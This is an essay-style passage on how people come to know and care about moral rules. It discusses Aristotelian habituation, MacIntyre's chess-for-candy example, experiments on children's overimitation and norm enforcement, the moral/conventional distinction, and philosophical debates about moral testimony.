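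Leo's father can tell him which acts are just, and Burnyeat agrees that a child needs someone to do this. But Burnyeat also thinks that practice itself gives knowledge. He cites Aristotle's remark that people grasp some starting points by induction, some by perception and some by habituation. Ancient commentators gave examples, such as learning by induction that all men breathe and by perception that fire is hot. On Burnyeat's interpretation, people learn what is just by getting used to doing it.

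Burnyeat explains how this could work by appealing to pleasure. Aristotle treats the pleasure or pain people take in their acts as a sign of their character. A man who abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate if he is glad to abstain and self-indulgent if he resents it. Similarly, a just man chooses just acts because they are just and therefore noble (*kalon*, also translated as "fine", which covers whatever is admirable in an act). So if Leo learns to enjoy sharing in the right way, he will enjoy its fairness and not only the praise he gets for it. Burnyeat sees no difference between learning to enjoy fairness for itself and learning that it is valuable in itself. Since Leo learns to enjoy fairness through practice, he also gains this knowledge through practice.

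Leo may have believed his father all along. But once he enjoys being fair, he has made the judgement his own, and he can say he has learned that sharing is just and mean it as he couldn't before. He still doesn't know why sharing is just, and he isn't yet virtuous.

The step from enjoying to knowing is doubtful. A boy who grows up with the code of the street may come to enjoy avenging a scuffed shoe as the honourable thing to do. It probably feels to him much as sharing feels to Leo. If Leo knows something and this boy doesn't, it is because Leo's father taught him to enjoy the right thing, not because of how much either boy enjoys what he does. Aristotle would probably accept this, since he says that the habits people form in youth make all the difference, and he expects legislators to see that citizens form good ones. But then it is less clear what Leo's enjoyment adds to his knowledge,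 beyond making him surer of what he already believed.

Burnyeat could reply that someone who has never enjoyed fairness doesn't understand what is good about it, just as someone who has only read about wine doesn't understand what is good about it. This seems less true of fairness than of wine, because anyone who has been given a smaller share than others has some idea what is good about equal shares.

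### Pain, punishment and shame

Curzer rejects the idea that pleasure leads learners to choose just acts for their own sake, because he doubts that they enjoy just acts in the first place. Leo loves cake, and giving half of it away is unpleasant for him. If he did enjoy sharing because it is fair, he would already be choosing it for its own sake, so the enjoyment couldn't explain how he came to do so. Even good people don't always enjoy acting well, since courage often gets them wounded. Aristotle says only that a brave man who stands his ground delights in it "or at least is not pained".

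On Curzer's reading, Aristotle thinks pain drives moral progress. At first Leo shares only because his father will otherwise send him to his room. Aristotle thinks most people likewise obey fear, not shame. If Leo improves, he begins to punish himself as his father used to, and feels ashamed of grabbing. He now wants to do what is right for its own sake, but often doesn't know what is right. When his father points out that the slice he took was unfair, he learns the lesson because he is ashamed.

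Leo then knows which acts are fair but still takes the bigger slice when he is hungry, a condition philosophers call incontinence. Because he regrets these lapses, he gradually stops taking the bigger slice, and later he stops resenting his sister's share. A teacher can usefully explain to him why sharing is just only after he reaches this stage.

In this sequence, Leo wants to do good acts before he can tell which acts are good. People usually suppose the reverse, that a child first learns what is fair and only later comes to care about it.

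Curzer admits that his stages are somewhat speculative, and the first transition is the least convincing. Many children who fear punishment just learn not to get caught. Saying that some internalise the punishment describes the change without explaining it. But he gives good reason to doubt that children learn to share mainly because they find it pleasant.

### Whether the right motive must come first

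Marta Jimenez tries to avoid this gap. In *Aristotle on Becoming Virtuous by Doing Virtuous Actions* (2016), she argues that learners have to act for the sake of the noble before they have virtuous characters. Her argument starts from the fact that playing the lyre produces both good and bad players, so what makes someone a good player must be playing well. If virtue is similar, people become just by acting well, which for Aristotle includes acting from the right motive. So at least occasionally, Leo has to share at least partly because sharing is noble. Jimenez later wrote a book on the subject, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses chapter by chapter in *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good*.

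Jimenez holds that people begin with a slight tendency to love what is noble, because otherwise the learner's love of the noble would have no source. She thinks shame helps this tendency grow. A learner who is prone to shame cares what decent people think of him, so he starts to ask what his actions show about his character.

The reviewer objects that this argument proves too much. According to Aristotle, acting well also requires a firm character. If learners had to meet all his conditions, Leo would need to be just before he could begin practising. The reviewer also quotes Aristotle's statement that the virtues arise in people neither by nature nor contrary to nature, which seems to rule out a natural head start. And through shame, a learner may come to love honour rather than nobility, or may absorb the bad values of a bad society.

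Jimenez has an answer to part of the worry about shame, because her learners care about the opinion of decent people, not everyone's. The objection about firm character is more damaging to her argument from the lyre. But it doesn't answer the question that led her to that argument, which is how someone who has never cared about fairness could start to care just by sharing cake.

Hampson (2022), in *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle*, thinks it is a mistake to demand that learners begin with virtuous motives, because what they discover by doing virtuous acts can change what moves them. She relies on a difference between doing something and watching someone else do it. Leo, for example, has watched his mother give away half her cake every Sunday and has noticed only that she ends up with less. When he gives away half of his own, he may find that he minds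 less than he expected and that his sister is delighted.

In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2021), a short essay based on an earlier article, Hampson says she thinks the learner pays close attention to a good person and the circumstances in which she acts, works out what acting like her would mean in his own life, and tries to see things as she does. Hampson compares him to a method actor rather than a mime artist. A child who used to think of his pocket money as something to spend on himself may come to see that it could help other people. In time, this way of seeing becomes his own.

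This is emulation, since the learner is trying to adopt his model's way of seeing as well as her conduct. Hampson acknowledges that Aristotle never says people become virtuous by imitating a virtuous person, and doesn't use the Greek word for imitation when he discusses moral development. She infers the role of imitation from his comparison of virtues with skills, which people usually learn by copying someone better, and from his remark in the *Poetics* that humans first learn by imitation.

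One difficulty is that Leo can't know what his mother sees until he sees it himself. Hampson replies that adults can direct his attention to what matters. *Acquiring Aristotelian Virtue* raises the further problem that a learner is never in quite the same situation as his model. If Leo has just stolen his sister's slice, he can't copy what his mother does after stealing one, because she doesn't steal them. She can tell him to apologise, but then he is following her advice rather than imitating her.

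Hampson's comparison with acting also shows that people can take up a perspective without keeping it. An actress who plays Medea sees the murder of Medea's children as a fitting revenge every evening, then goes home and puts her own children to bed. Hampson says imitation changes people only under certain conditions, and quotes Plato's warning that imitations kept up long past youth settle into habits of body, speech and mind. Leo may be more likely to change than the actress, because nobody expects him to stop sharing when he gets home.

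Hampson seems right that learners don't need the virtuous motive at the start. People often come to love things they first did for other reasons, such as gardening or their jobs. But whether Leo discovers anything depends partly on what he pays attention to. If he shares his cake to earn half an hour of television and watches the clock, he may not notice his sister at all. Even if he does notice her, he must be capable of being affected by her pleasure to discover anything from it.

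So Hampson and Jimenez are closer than they first appear. Hampson's learner also needs Jimenez's "tendency to love the noble" if that means only that a child can be pleased by such things, but not if it means that the child already shares because sharing is noble. Neither account explains how someone could begin to care if nothing of this sort could ever please him.

### The child who plays chess for candy

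Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) contains a well-known example of a learner who starts with the wrong motive. O'Leary quotes it in full in *Socratic Virtue Through Thick and Thin*. MacIntyre wants to teach chess to a very intelligent seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn it but badly wants candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing with him once a week, and another 50 cents' worth for winning. He promises to play so that winning will be difficult but not impossible.

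In MacIntyre's example, a child who plays chess only for candy has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes the child will come to care about what chess itself offers, such as a special kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. If he cheats after that, he defeats his own purpose in playing.

MacIntyre calls these goods internal to chess, unlike candy, which a child could get in many other ways. He uses "practice" only for complex, cooperative activities with goods and standards of their own. Chess and farming are practices in this sense, but neither noughts and crosses nor planting turnips is. Taking off one's shoes at the door is presumably too simple to be a practice, though hospitality as a whole might be one.

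Before the change, the child already knows the rules, can tell a strong move from a weak one, and has to know what cheating is to do it well. He could even become a better player than many people who love the game. He may also know that the others at a chess club would despise him for cheating. But he has no reason of his own to play fairly when nobody is looking.

When MacIntyre's arrangement works, it works because the child can't honestly win the extra candy without thinking about the game, and that thinking is also what people who love chess enjoy. If MacIntyre had rewarded him for looking thoughtful, he would have learned to do that instead. Parents who reward children for sharing face the same problem, because a child can collect the reward without thinking about the person he shares with.

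Chess may also be easier to come to love than justice. Most people enjoy a game more as they get better at it, whereas many adults are able to share and still dislike it. MacIntyre only hopes that the child's motive will change, though he describes a familiar way it might, which shows that new motives needn't be mysterious. But the child could presumably enjoy a puzzle before he saw a chessboard, so the example doesn't apply to a learner who could never enjoy what the practice offers.

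### Eddy, who copies manners to get away

Eddy, the narrator of Édouard Louis's novels, has a stronger, more adult version of the wrong motive. He grows up in a poor village in northern France and wants to escape, so he copies even his friends' table manners and the way they laugh.

Writers on moral education usually contrast emulation, which is deliberate and leads to virtue, with imitation, which they describe as unconscious and automatic. *Blurring the Lines between Imitation and Emulation in Moral Development* uses Eddy's "deliberate imitation" to show that copying can be purposeful without aiming at virtue. Eddy chooses for himself what to copy, and the article concludes that teachers may have less control than they think over which of their actions pupils take as examples.

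Eddy probably knows more about his friends' manners than they do, because he has had to learn deliberately what they picked up as children without noticing. To pass as one of them, he also has to know which customs people care about and who will take offence at what. Beth has to know such things too, because she wants her landlord's good opinion, but Eddy has much more at stake.

But a laugh can help Eddy fit in as much as a thank-you can, so he has no need to ask which of them does anything for the person he is talking to. The chess-playing child has to pay attention to good moves to win, whereas Eddy can succeed by paying attention to what marks people out as middle class, and only some of that has to do with respect.

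Eddy admires these people and is ashamed of where he comes from. Curzer and Jimenez both think that shame helps people become good, but it can teach Eddy about justice only if he is ashamed of injustice. A person could be intensely ashamed of bad table manners and hardly ever ashamed of treating someone badly.

### What a learner who is never moved knows

Suppose Leo keeps sharing all his life, first to avoid trouble and later for his reputation, but never cares about fairness. He correctly believes that sharing is just.

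On Burnyeat's view, Leo has learned this only in the weak sense that his father taught it to him. He hasn't found out for himself that it is true. He could still know it, if someone can know a moral truth just from hearing it from a reliable person, but he would know it as he might know the height of a mountain he has never seen.

On Curzer's reading, Leo knows less. He is still one of "the many", who act well only from fear or for advantage, and who Aristotle says have no conception of the noble because they have never tasted it. Leo knows which acts people punish, perhaps very precisely, but when he calls those acts "unjust" he may mean little more than that people punish them.

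Hampson seems to hold that seeing an act as fine is enough to motivate a person to do it. If that is right, Leo has never seen sharing as fine, however often he has shared. He can still know how it looks to his mother, as a novelist can know how a theft looks to a thief.

O'Leary reaches a similar result about debts. Someone who rejects the practice of buying and selling no longer thinks he owes the grocer money. But he can still understand why owing money gives people who do buy and sell a reason to pay. Likewise, Leo could understand perfectly well why fairness is a reason for his sister, and predict what she will do because of it, without treating it as a reason for himself.

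On another reading, practice teaches even good learners rather little. Harley, in *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, argues that habituation doesn't involve reason at all. A successful learner ends up wanting honour and fearing shame, and understands "the noble" only as "honorable action" until a teacher explains more. If this is right, a grown-up Leo who truly wants honour knows about as much of the noble as habit alone could have taught him. Hampson disputes the premise in *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos*, saying that calling habituation "non-rational" is misleading, especially if it stops people from asking what learners do and gain when they practise.

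*Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics* (Jimenez 2019) gives the fullest account of what Leo could know. Jimenez argues that good habits teach people what is worth aiming at and why a virtuous act is worth choosing, while experience (*empeiria*) teaches them to recognise the situation they are in and find a way to achieve their aim. Leo has had decades of experience, so he may be very good at dividing an inheritance without starting a quarrel, and better at it than a kind person who has never had to do it.

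Jimenez uses Aristotle's comparison of professional soldiers with citizens who fight for their city. The citizens have little experience and fight less well, but they have good habits that the professionals lack. Aristotle says that the professionals are the first to run when the danger becomes too great, while the citizens think running disgraceful and die at their posts. On Jimenez's view, a professional who runs away doesn't properly appreciate what he was fighting for. But he may know quite well that the city is worth defending and just prefer to stay alive, and his running fits either explanation.

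## Young children who copy and then enforce the rule

Leo's father told him what was just. Young children also copy many actions that nobody tells them to copy, including steps that achieve nothing, and they correct people who do things differently. Psychologists have studied both habits in experiments, which provide some direct evidence about how a person gets from "this is done" to "this ought to be done".

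### Copying steps that do nothing

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 three- and four-year-olds at nurseries in Scotland with a puzzle box. A demonstrator tapped a bolt on top of the box, removed it and poked a rod into the hole underneath. Then she opened a door at the front, put the rod in and pulled out a reward, which was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children. A barrier inside the box separated the top hole from the reward, so her actions on top were useless. One version of the box was opaque and hid the barrier, while the other was transparent.

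Chimpanzees who started with the opaque box copied the useless part, and a median of 59% of their pokes went into the top hole. When they moved to the transparent box, the median fell to 6%. Those who started with the transparent box mostly ignored the top hole from the beginning. In separate tests, the same animals usually chose a rake that could reach the food over one that couldn't, so they probably saw that the rod was hitting a barrier.

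The children copied the useless part whether or not they could see the barrier. Among those who started with the opaque box, a median of 71% of pokes went into the top hole, compared with 80% with the transparent box. Horner and Whiten call what the chimpanzees did with the transparent box "emulation", which in this field means getting the same result by one's own method.

The children copied the experimenter even when she was out of the room, which suggests they weren't just trying to please her. In a pilot study, children had told her that the game was about copying and were eager to show her how well they could do it. So in the main study she told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, then left while a hidden camera filmed them. They typically put the bolt and the door back before they called her, so she couldn't have told from the box what they had done. Ann,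 the guest who copies others to avoid a fuss, would probably have gone straight for the sticker.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named this habit overimitation in *The hidden structure of overimitation* and tried to train children out of it. Children aged three to five learned to pick out the unnecessary step in an adult's actions, such as stroking the side of a plastic jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. According to Medical Xpress' *Humans appear hardwired to learn by 'over-imitation'* (2007), the training was meant to teach them that the adult was unreliable. The children still copied the needless steps when they later watched adults get a toy turtle out of a box. Children kept copying such steps even when the researchers told them to copy only what was necessary.

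Lyons and colleagues conclude that the children had formed a false belief about how the object worked. Unlike a jar, an unfamiliar box might need odd preliminary steps, and an adult who performs them deliberately seems to know what they are. If this is the whole explanation, overimitation involves no belief about what anyone ought to do. A child who removes the bolt because she thinks the door won't open otherwise isn't following a rule, and neither is someone who turns a key twice because he thinks the lock needs it.

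Confusion about the box probably isn't the whole explanation, because adults overimitate too. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, an accomplice posing as another visitor got a reward out of the box using both useful and useless actions. Nobody pressed the onlookers to copy, but most of the children and most of the adults repeated every useless action. Some of the adults may have done so as a precaution, since the extra steps took little effort and exhibits often don't work reliably.

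Children outside the West overimitate too. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reviews experiments in which San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia overimitated as often as preschoolers in Brisbane. Aka children, who grow up among foragers in central Africa, overimitated much less than the children of their Ngandu farming neighbours, although they were still more likely than not to copy the useless actions. So upbringing seems to affect how much children overimitate.

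### Correcting a puppet

Someone can copy an action without thinking that anyone has to do it. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested whether children think others have to do it by watching how they responded when somebody else acted differently. An adult showed German two- and three-year-olds how to push a block across a board with a wooden bat until it fell into a gutter, and called this "daxing". The adult also tipped the board so the block slid down by itself, but treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet called Max announced that he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In a control condition, the adult presented pushing and tipping as two possible actions, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

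The three-year-olds objected more often when tipping was a mistake, and some said things like "It does not go like this!" The two-year-olds also objected more in that condition, but mostly by giving orders, such as telling Max to take the stick. An order may express only a preference, but a simple dislike of tipping wouldn't explain the difference between conditions, because Max did exactly the same thing in both.

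In a second experiment, three-year-olds learned a game in which players put building blocks through holes in a wall, and then Max built something with the blocks instead. The children protested much more if he had said he would dax than if he had said he would rather build. They evidently thought the rule applied only to someone who had joined the game. Two-year-olds showed the same pattern with a simpler game, though they again protested by giving orders. A guest needs to make a similar distinction to take off her shoes in the flat but keep them on in the lift.

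*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules that define a game aren't social norms, so we can learn little about children's grasp of norms from their grasp of games. Someone who moves a pawn backwards is no longer playing chess, but a guest can break a social norm by keeping her boots on and still be a guest. According to the article, children start to learn norms in their first year by engaging emotionally with other people, and the norms in their everyday play are negotiable. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) also questions how much this method can reveal about early normative understanding.

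The objection has some force, because a child who tells Max that he isn't daxing may be correcting his vocabulary, as she would if he called a cat a dog. In that case, she thinks Max has made a mistake, but not that he has treated anyone badly. Still, she is doing more than copying, because she is holding him to a standard she learned by watching and joining in.

### A rule from a rubbish bag

The adult in the daxing experiments named the game and made clear which action was wrong. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, removed these hints. In one experiment, 48 three-year-olds each saw an adult find junk on the child's chair and put it in a rubbish bag. Later an adult rummaged in the bag, laughed at what she found and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. For some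 children, she first made eye contact and said "Look!" For others, the adult was a stranger at the next table who did it deliberately but ignored the child. For the rest, the stranger did it by accident and said "Oops!"

Max had been asleep through this. He woke up, put the wood on top of the shell instead of behind it, and moved it forward just as well. Each child saw four such episodes, and the researchers counted the ones in which the child protested. They also ran an earlier experiment with another 48 children, in which the objects came from the woman's own bag and some looked like proper tools.

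| What the child saw | Objects from her own bag: average protests out of 4 | Objects from the rubbish bag: average protests out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An adult acting for the child's benefit | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| A stranger acting deliberately | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| A stranger acting by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

With the rubbish bag, children objected about a fifth of the time when Max departed from an action that a stranger had apparently just made up. Confusion about causes doesn't easily explain this, because the children could see that Max's way worked. The researchers call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists" and say that they leap from "is" to "ought". David Hume's famous claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" concerns logic, so it isn't threatened by the fact that three-year-olds make this inference.

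The researchers acknowledge that the rates are low. They suggest that some children were too shy to intervene, but they had already excluded a few who never corrected or helped Max during the warm-up. They also counted some behaviour as protest that needn't involve an "ought". A child who told the adult "He does it differently!" may only have thought the difference worth mentioning. But children hardly ever mentioned it when Max did it differently from the stranger who said "Oops!" The children seem to have taken the deliberate action, but not the accident, as showing how to do it.

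The beginnings of this may come earlier. *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019) reports that toddlers who were taught a simple game-like action corrected people who did it another way. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish this from what children do at about three, when they start to enforce norms impersonally and talk about how "it" is done.

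The guest at the door found it hard to get from "this is done here" to "this ought to be done". Some three-year-olds seem to make this inference so readily that they form false beliefs, such as that snail shells ought to be pushed from behind. Rottman's experiments on testimony suggest that children are similarly ready to believe what people tell them.

A child may well know how people do things in his family just from watching them. The tendency that makes him right about shoes would also make him wrong about snail shells, but the researchers had to go to some trouble to set up a deliberate, pointless action with no custom behind it. When adults at home do something odd on purpose, such as clinking glasses before they drink, there is usually a custom behind it. Like the guest who copied her host's rule about the back stairs, though, the child wouldn't find out from watching whether the customs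 are any good.

Enforcing a rule also doesn't show that a child cares about what the rule protects. The supposed rule about the snail shell protects nothing. So even a child who strictly enforces a rule may have no idea what it is for, and we shouldn't take his indignation as evidence that he values respect or fairness.

### Wrong even if the teacher allows it

Children do treat some rules as more than "how it's done". From the 1970s, psychologists including Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and Larry Nucci asked children about different kinds of bad behaviour. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) describe the usual procedure in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*. The researcher tells the child about someone who, for example, pulls another child's hair or talks in class without being called on. She asks whether this is wrong and how bad it is. Then she asks whether it would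 be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong in other places, and why.

Children as young as three and a half tend to say that hurting someone would still be wrong without a rule against it, and they mention the harm or unfairness. They tend to think talking out of turn is less serious and that the teacher could allow it. Turiel calls the first kind of rule moral and the second conventional. Researchers have found the same pattern in many countries and religions.

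An adult may say "We don't do that" both to a child who pulls hair and to one who comes to breakfast without a shirt. If children learned both rules only by copying other people, they would have no reason to think, as they do, that a teacher could cancel the rule about shirts but not the one about pulling hair.

Many moral rules are prohibitions, which give a child little to copy. At breakfast he sees nobody pulling hair and nobody juggling, and he has to find out in some other way that only pulling hair is wrong.

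A child might learn to distinguish moral rules from conventions by how adults correct him. A parent is likely to say "Look, you've made her cry" if he pulls a girl's hair, and "Put a shirt on" if he comes to breakfast without one. But a parent who points out that the girl is crying has done more than show him what people do.

Turiel and his followers think that children construct the distinction through their dealings with other people. Others argue that knowledge of it is innate. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that children learn the content of both kinds of rule from the people around them, but are born with a tendency to be upset by certain consequences, such as someone's suffering. On his view, this tendency leads them to treat rules against upsetting actions as serious and independent of authority.

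This would explain why Nichols found that American children gave the "moral" answers about disgusting breaches of table manners, even though nobody gets hurt. Other findings suggest that culture matters too. Children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave most of the "moral" answers about calling a teacher by his first name, and Orthodox Jewish children in the United States said that breaking some religious rules was wrong regardless of authority. So the test may not pick out a category that people everywhere reserve for harm and injustice.

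### Whipping a drunken sailor

These findings left open whether people always give the "moral" answers when someone does get hurt. Kelly and colleagues noticed that researchers had tested this almost entirely with playground offences, even with murderers in prison. They asked 1,635 adults online about a wider range of cases, such as a teacher spanking a disruptive pupil or a sergeant roughing up commandos in a mock interrogation. Each person judged one case twice, once with the act allowed and once with it prohibited, in either order.

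| Harmful action | Said it was OK when not prohibited | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Many also thought it was OK for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor three hundred years ago but not in 2004. Kelly and colleagues conclude that whether people judge harm to be wrong can depend on authority, time and place, and that there is reason to doubt all the main conclusions researchers have drawn from the test.

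That seems too strong. In four of the six cases in the table, most people condemned the action even when nobody had prohibited it (86% for hair-pulling). Permission made a large difference, but often only to a minority. *Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* points out that several of the victims, such as the sailor and the pupil, are being punished for wrongdoing. It is plausible that people need authority to punish someone, but that no authority could make it right to hurt an innocent person for fun. *The morality of harm* (2009) also disputes the conclusion, arguing that people weigh a range of concerns when they judge harmful actions.

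The survey shows that asking whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it is a poor general test of whether someone regards a rule as moral. An adult who thinks a sergeant may rough up commandos only with permission could still have moral reasons for that view. But the survey included only adults, so it doesn't show that preschoolers fail to distinguish hair-pulling from talking out of turn.

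Kelly and colleagues also tested Nichols's theory with a funeral ritual in which people eat parts of their dead relatives. If strong feelings made people apply a rule everywhere, respondents should have condemned the ritual equally wherever it took place. But 74% accepted it when it took place in foreign cultures, and only 56% when it took place in Northern California. Nichols could answer that people feel less disgust at a custom on the other side of the world. The survey didn't measure disgust, so it can't rule this out.

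### Why children see rules everywhere

Children may see rules so readily because humans have evolved to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes how people in a community learn its norms, comply with them and put pressure on those who don't, which helps keep its social arrangements stable. Many psychologists think people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for this. That view would fit the rubbish-bag experiment, in which children came up with a rule that nobody had given them.

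The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes rejects this view in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. She starts from how people observably comply with norms, enforce them and comment on them, and thinks general-purpose learning can explain much of this behaviour. Children learn from reward, for instance, and from whatever they have come to pay attention to. On her account, people pass particular rules on to each new generation, and their behaviour also builds the mental processes that generation uses to grasp rules.

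By the age of three, a child has heard "Not like that" many times and has often pleased people by doing things their way. He might well have concluded that there is usually a right way to handle objects, so the rubbish-bag experiment doesn't count much against Heyes. The difference between Aka and Ngandu children also fits her view, since it suggests that copying depends partly on experience, though experience could also adjust an inherited mechanism. Heyes has more trouble explaining where words like "ought" come from. If children learn to think in terms of rules partly from people's comments about rules, she has to explain how anyone began to make such comments.

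Or perhaps children copy and enforce because they want to belong. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that children's readiness to see norms may come from an early desire to identify with their cultural group. This is the motive closest to that of the guest who takes off her shoes to fit in. But it doesn't easily explain why children copied useless steps when alone in a room, or why adults at the zoo copied a passing stranger. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied antisocial and prosocial models equally, and came to prefer the prosocial ones only when they realised there was more than one way to do the task. So wanting to belong may affect whom children copy once they see they have a choice, without being the reason they copy in the first place.

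On any of these accounts, a child can learn how people do things by copying them, and can come to believe that everyone should do them that way. None of these accounts explains why he would think that a teacher can permit talking but not hair-pulling. The obvious explanation is the girl's distress, which shows him that pulling hair hurts and may also upset him. Children's answers in Turiel's test don't show whether the information or the feeling could teach him the difference, because most children presumably have both.

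A child unmoved by crying could still learn that pulling hair hurts, and that it would hurt whatever the teacher said. If he also knew that hurting people is wrong, he could work out that pulling hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it. But he couldn't learn that hurting people is wrong just by noticing that they cry.

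## A person who believes it is wrong because someone said so

Someone could tell the boy who is unmoved by crying that hurting people is wrong. Parents tell children such things every day, and hardly anyone objects, but philosophers are much less comfortable with adults who get their moral beliefs this way.

Many papers on moral testimony discuss a case that Alison Hills invented. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, quotes it in full. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. She doesn't think about them any further. Instead she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. She believes this because she knows her friend is normally reliable.

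A friend's statement that an act is wrong is moral testimony, and believing it only because the friend said so is deference. Hills calls the testimony "pure" if the speaker gives no reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares two things a friend might say, that the taco truck is open and that eating carne asada is morally wrong. Nobody disputes that a hearer can justifiably take the friend's word about the truck, but it is far less clear that she can do so about the moral claim.

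### How knowledge passes from one person to another

Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, describes a conversation about tax in which someone says how many millions a 1% rise in sales tax would bring in. When all goes well, her listener gains knowledge roughly as follows:

1. She knows the figure and states it sincerely.
2. He understands her, and has some reason to think she knows about tax.
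3. He has no stronger evidence that she is wrong.
4. He believes the figure because she said it.

He then knows the figure too, although he couldn't say how she arrived at it. The second step needn't involve much checking. Howell (2012) points out in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* that people take directions from strangers. If they first had to establish that a source was reliable, they would also have to establish that their evidence for this was reliable, and so on without end.

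Eleanor's friend might fail at the first step if nobody has moral knowledge to pass on. Hills replies that someone who believed this should stop making moral judgements, whereas critics of deference want Eleanor to make up her own mind. Some philosophers think the second step fails because Eleanor can't understand a moral claim without knowing the reasons for it. Hills finds this implausible, since people understand "that remark was unkind" before they find out what was unkind about it. Others say that moral knowledge is a kind of know-how, like knowing how to swim, which people can't learn by being told. Some moral knowledge is know-how, but Eleanor only wants to find out whether something is wrong.

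Eleanor's real difficulty is whether her friend is reliable about meat. Sliwa points out that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about this, so Eleanor could easily have asked an equally trustworthy friend and come to believe the opposite. Even if eating meat is wrong, she may not know it. The owner of a painting has the same problem if some experts say it is a Monet and others say it is a fake. So the standard example of moral testimony is probably a poor example of moral knowledge, but only because the question is controversial.

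Harman gives a better example. Kevin is deciding whether to fail a student who has had personal problems and hasn't finished the main paper for his course. He emails Lois, a more experienced colleague, who is in a hurry and replies only that failing the student would be wrong. Harman thinks Kevin now knows this, and it is hard to see why the knowledge would fail to pass from Lois to him.

None of the four steps requires Kevin to care about the student. Suppose he doesn't, and has asked only because his head of department hates complaints. Sliwa imagines Eleanor with a similar motive, as a teenager who is desperate to fit in and wants to know whether her friends think eating meat is wrong. Sliwa says that this Eleanor isn't really asking for moral advice. That seems right, but the reason is that she is asking about her friends' opinions, not that she wants to fit in. A schoolgirl who looks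 up the date of a battle only to pass an exam still learns the date. Likewise, Kevin can learn that it would be wrong to fail the student even if he asks only to protect himself.

Motivational internalists would say that if Kevin is rational and his new belief doesn't move him at all, it isn't a moral judgement. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, describe a related view that people either can't or shouldn't form moral judgements without the feelings that go with them, which are hard to acquire from testimony. If they can't, and Kevin lacks those feelings, he has learned only what Lois thinks.

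Lee and colleagues also explore a compromise, on which testimony never justifies forming a moral judgement but sometimes justifies revising one. A diner who works out her share of the bill as £17.88 should become less sure when the other nine all get £17.99. Similarly, a confident meat-eater might become less confident on hearing that sensible people disagree with him. But this wouldn't help the boy who is unmoved by crying, because he has no judgement to revise if he has no view about whether hurting people is wrong.

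### What Eleanor's friend leaves out

Hills thinks Eleanor's friend could give her knowledge that eating meat is wrong, but not an understanding of why. If the reason is that it makes animals suffer, Eleanor must be able to explain this in her own words and apply it to a similar case, such as buying leather, to pass Hills's tests for understanding. Being told "it's wrong" doesn't enable her to do that. Hills thinks this matters because a virtuous person is sensitive to moral reasons herself. Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, quotes her as saying that such a person is "her own moral compass", which is different from having access to one. Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to may mean well, but he isn't responding to those reasons.

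In her 2015 paper, Hills suggests that moral judgements may not aim at knowledge. Ordinary beliefs do, so they should respond to reliable testimony. She proposes a belief-like state called a "ulief", which aims at a judgement made using one's own understanding. If Eleanor wants a ulief, her friend can give her knowledge without giving her what she needs. This would explain why people who trust an adviser completely may still want to make up their own minds.

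But an answer can fall short of the ideal without being bad. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives knowledge without understanding, but denies that this is a reason to ignore reliable testimony. Hills herself has conceded much of this. She says that a temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but some people who try to do the same will fail. Similarly, some people would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told.

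Other critics think testimony can convey more than this. Sliwa points out that the friend could have said that eating meat is wrong because it is cruel, and Eleanor would then also have the reason. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, argues that understanding why an act is wrong is the same as knowing why it is wrong. Testimony could presumably pass on that knowledge too, although Eleanor would still need practice to apply the reason to leather.

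Sliwa later argued in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. On this view, Eleanor doesn't lack anything different in kind from knowledge. She has one answer, but we don't know how well she could find others. Deferring may even help her get better at finding them. Sliwa's earlier paper describes Anna, who can't always tell whether her emails are rude and asks a friend who can. If Anna keeps asking, she may get better at telling for herself, much as a junior doctor learns to read X-rays by consulting a senior one.

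Howell invented two characters who illustrate the difference between these accounts. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. He looks up whether causing unnecessary pain is bad and whether one may hang an innocent man to prevent a race riot, then works out and explains everything else himself. Ursula reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it, but she is bad at giving reasons and not much better at following them.

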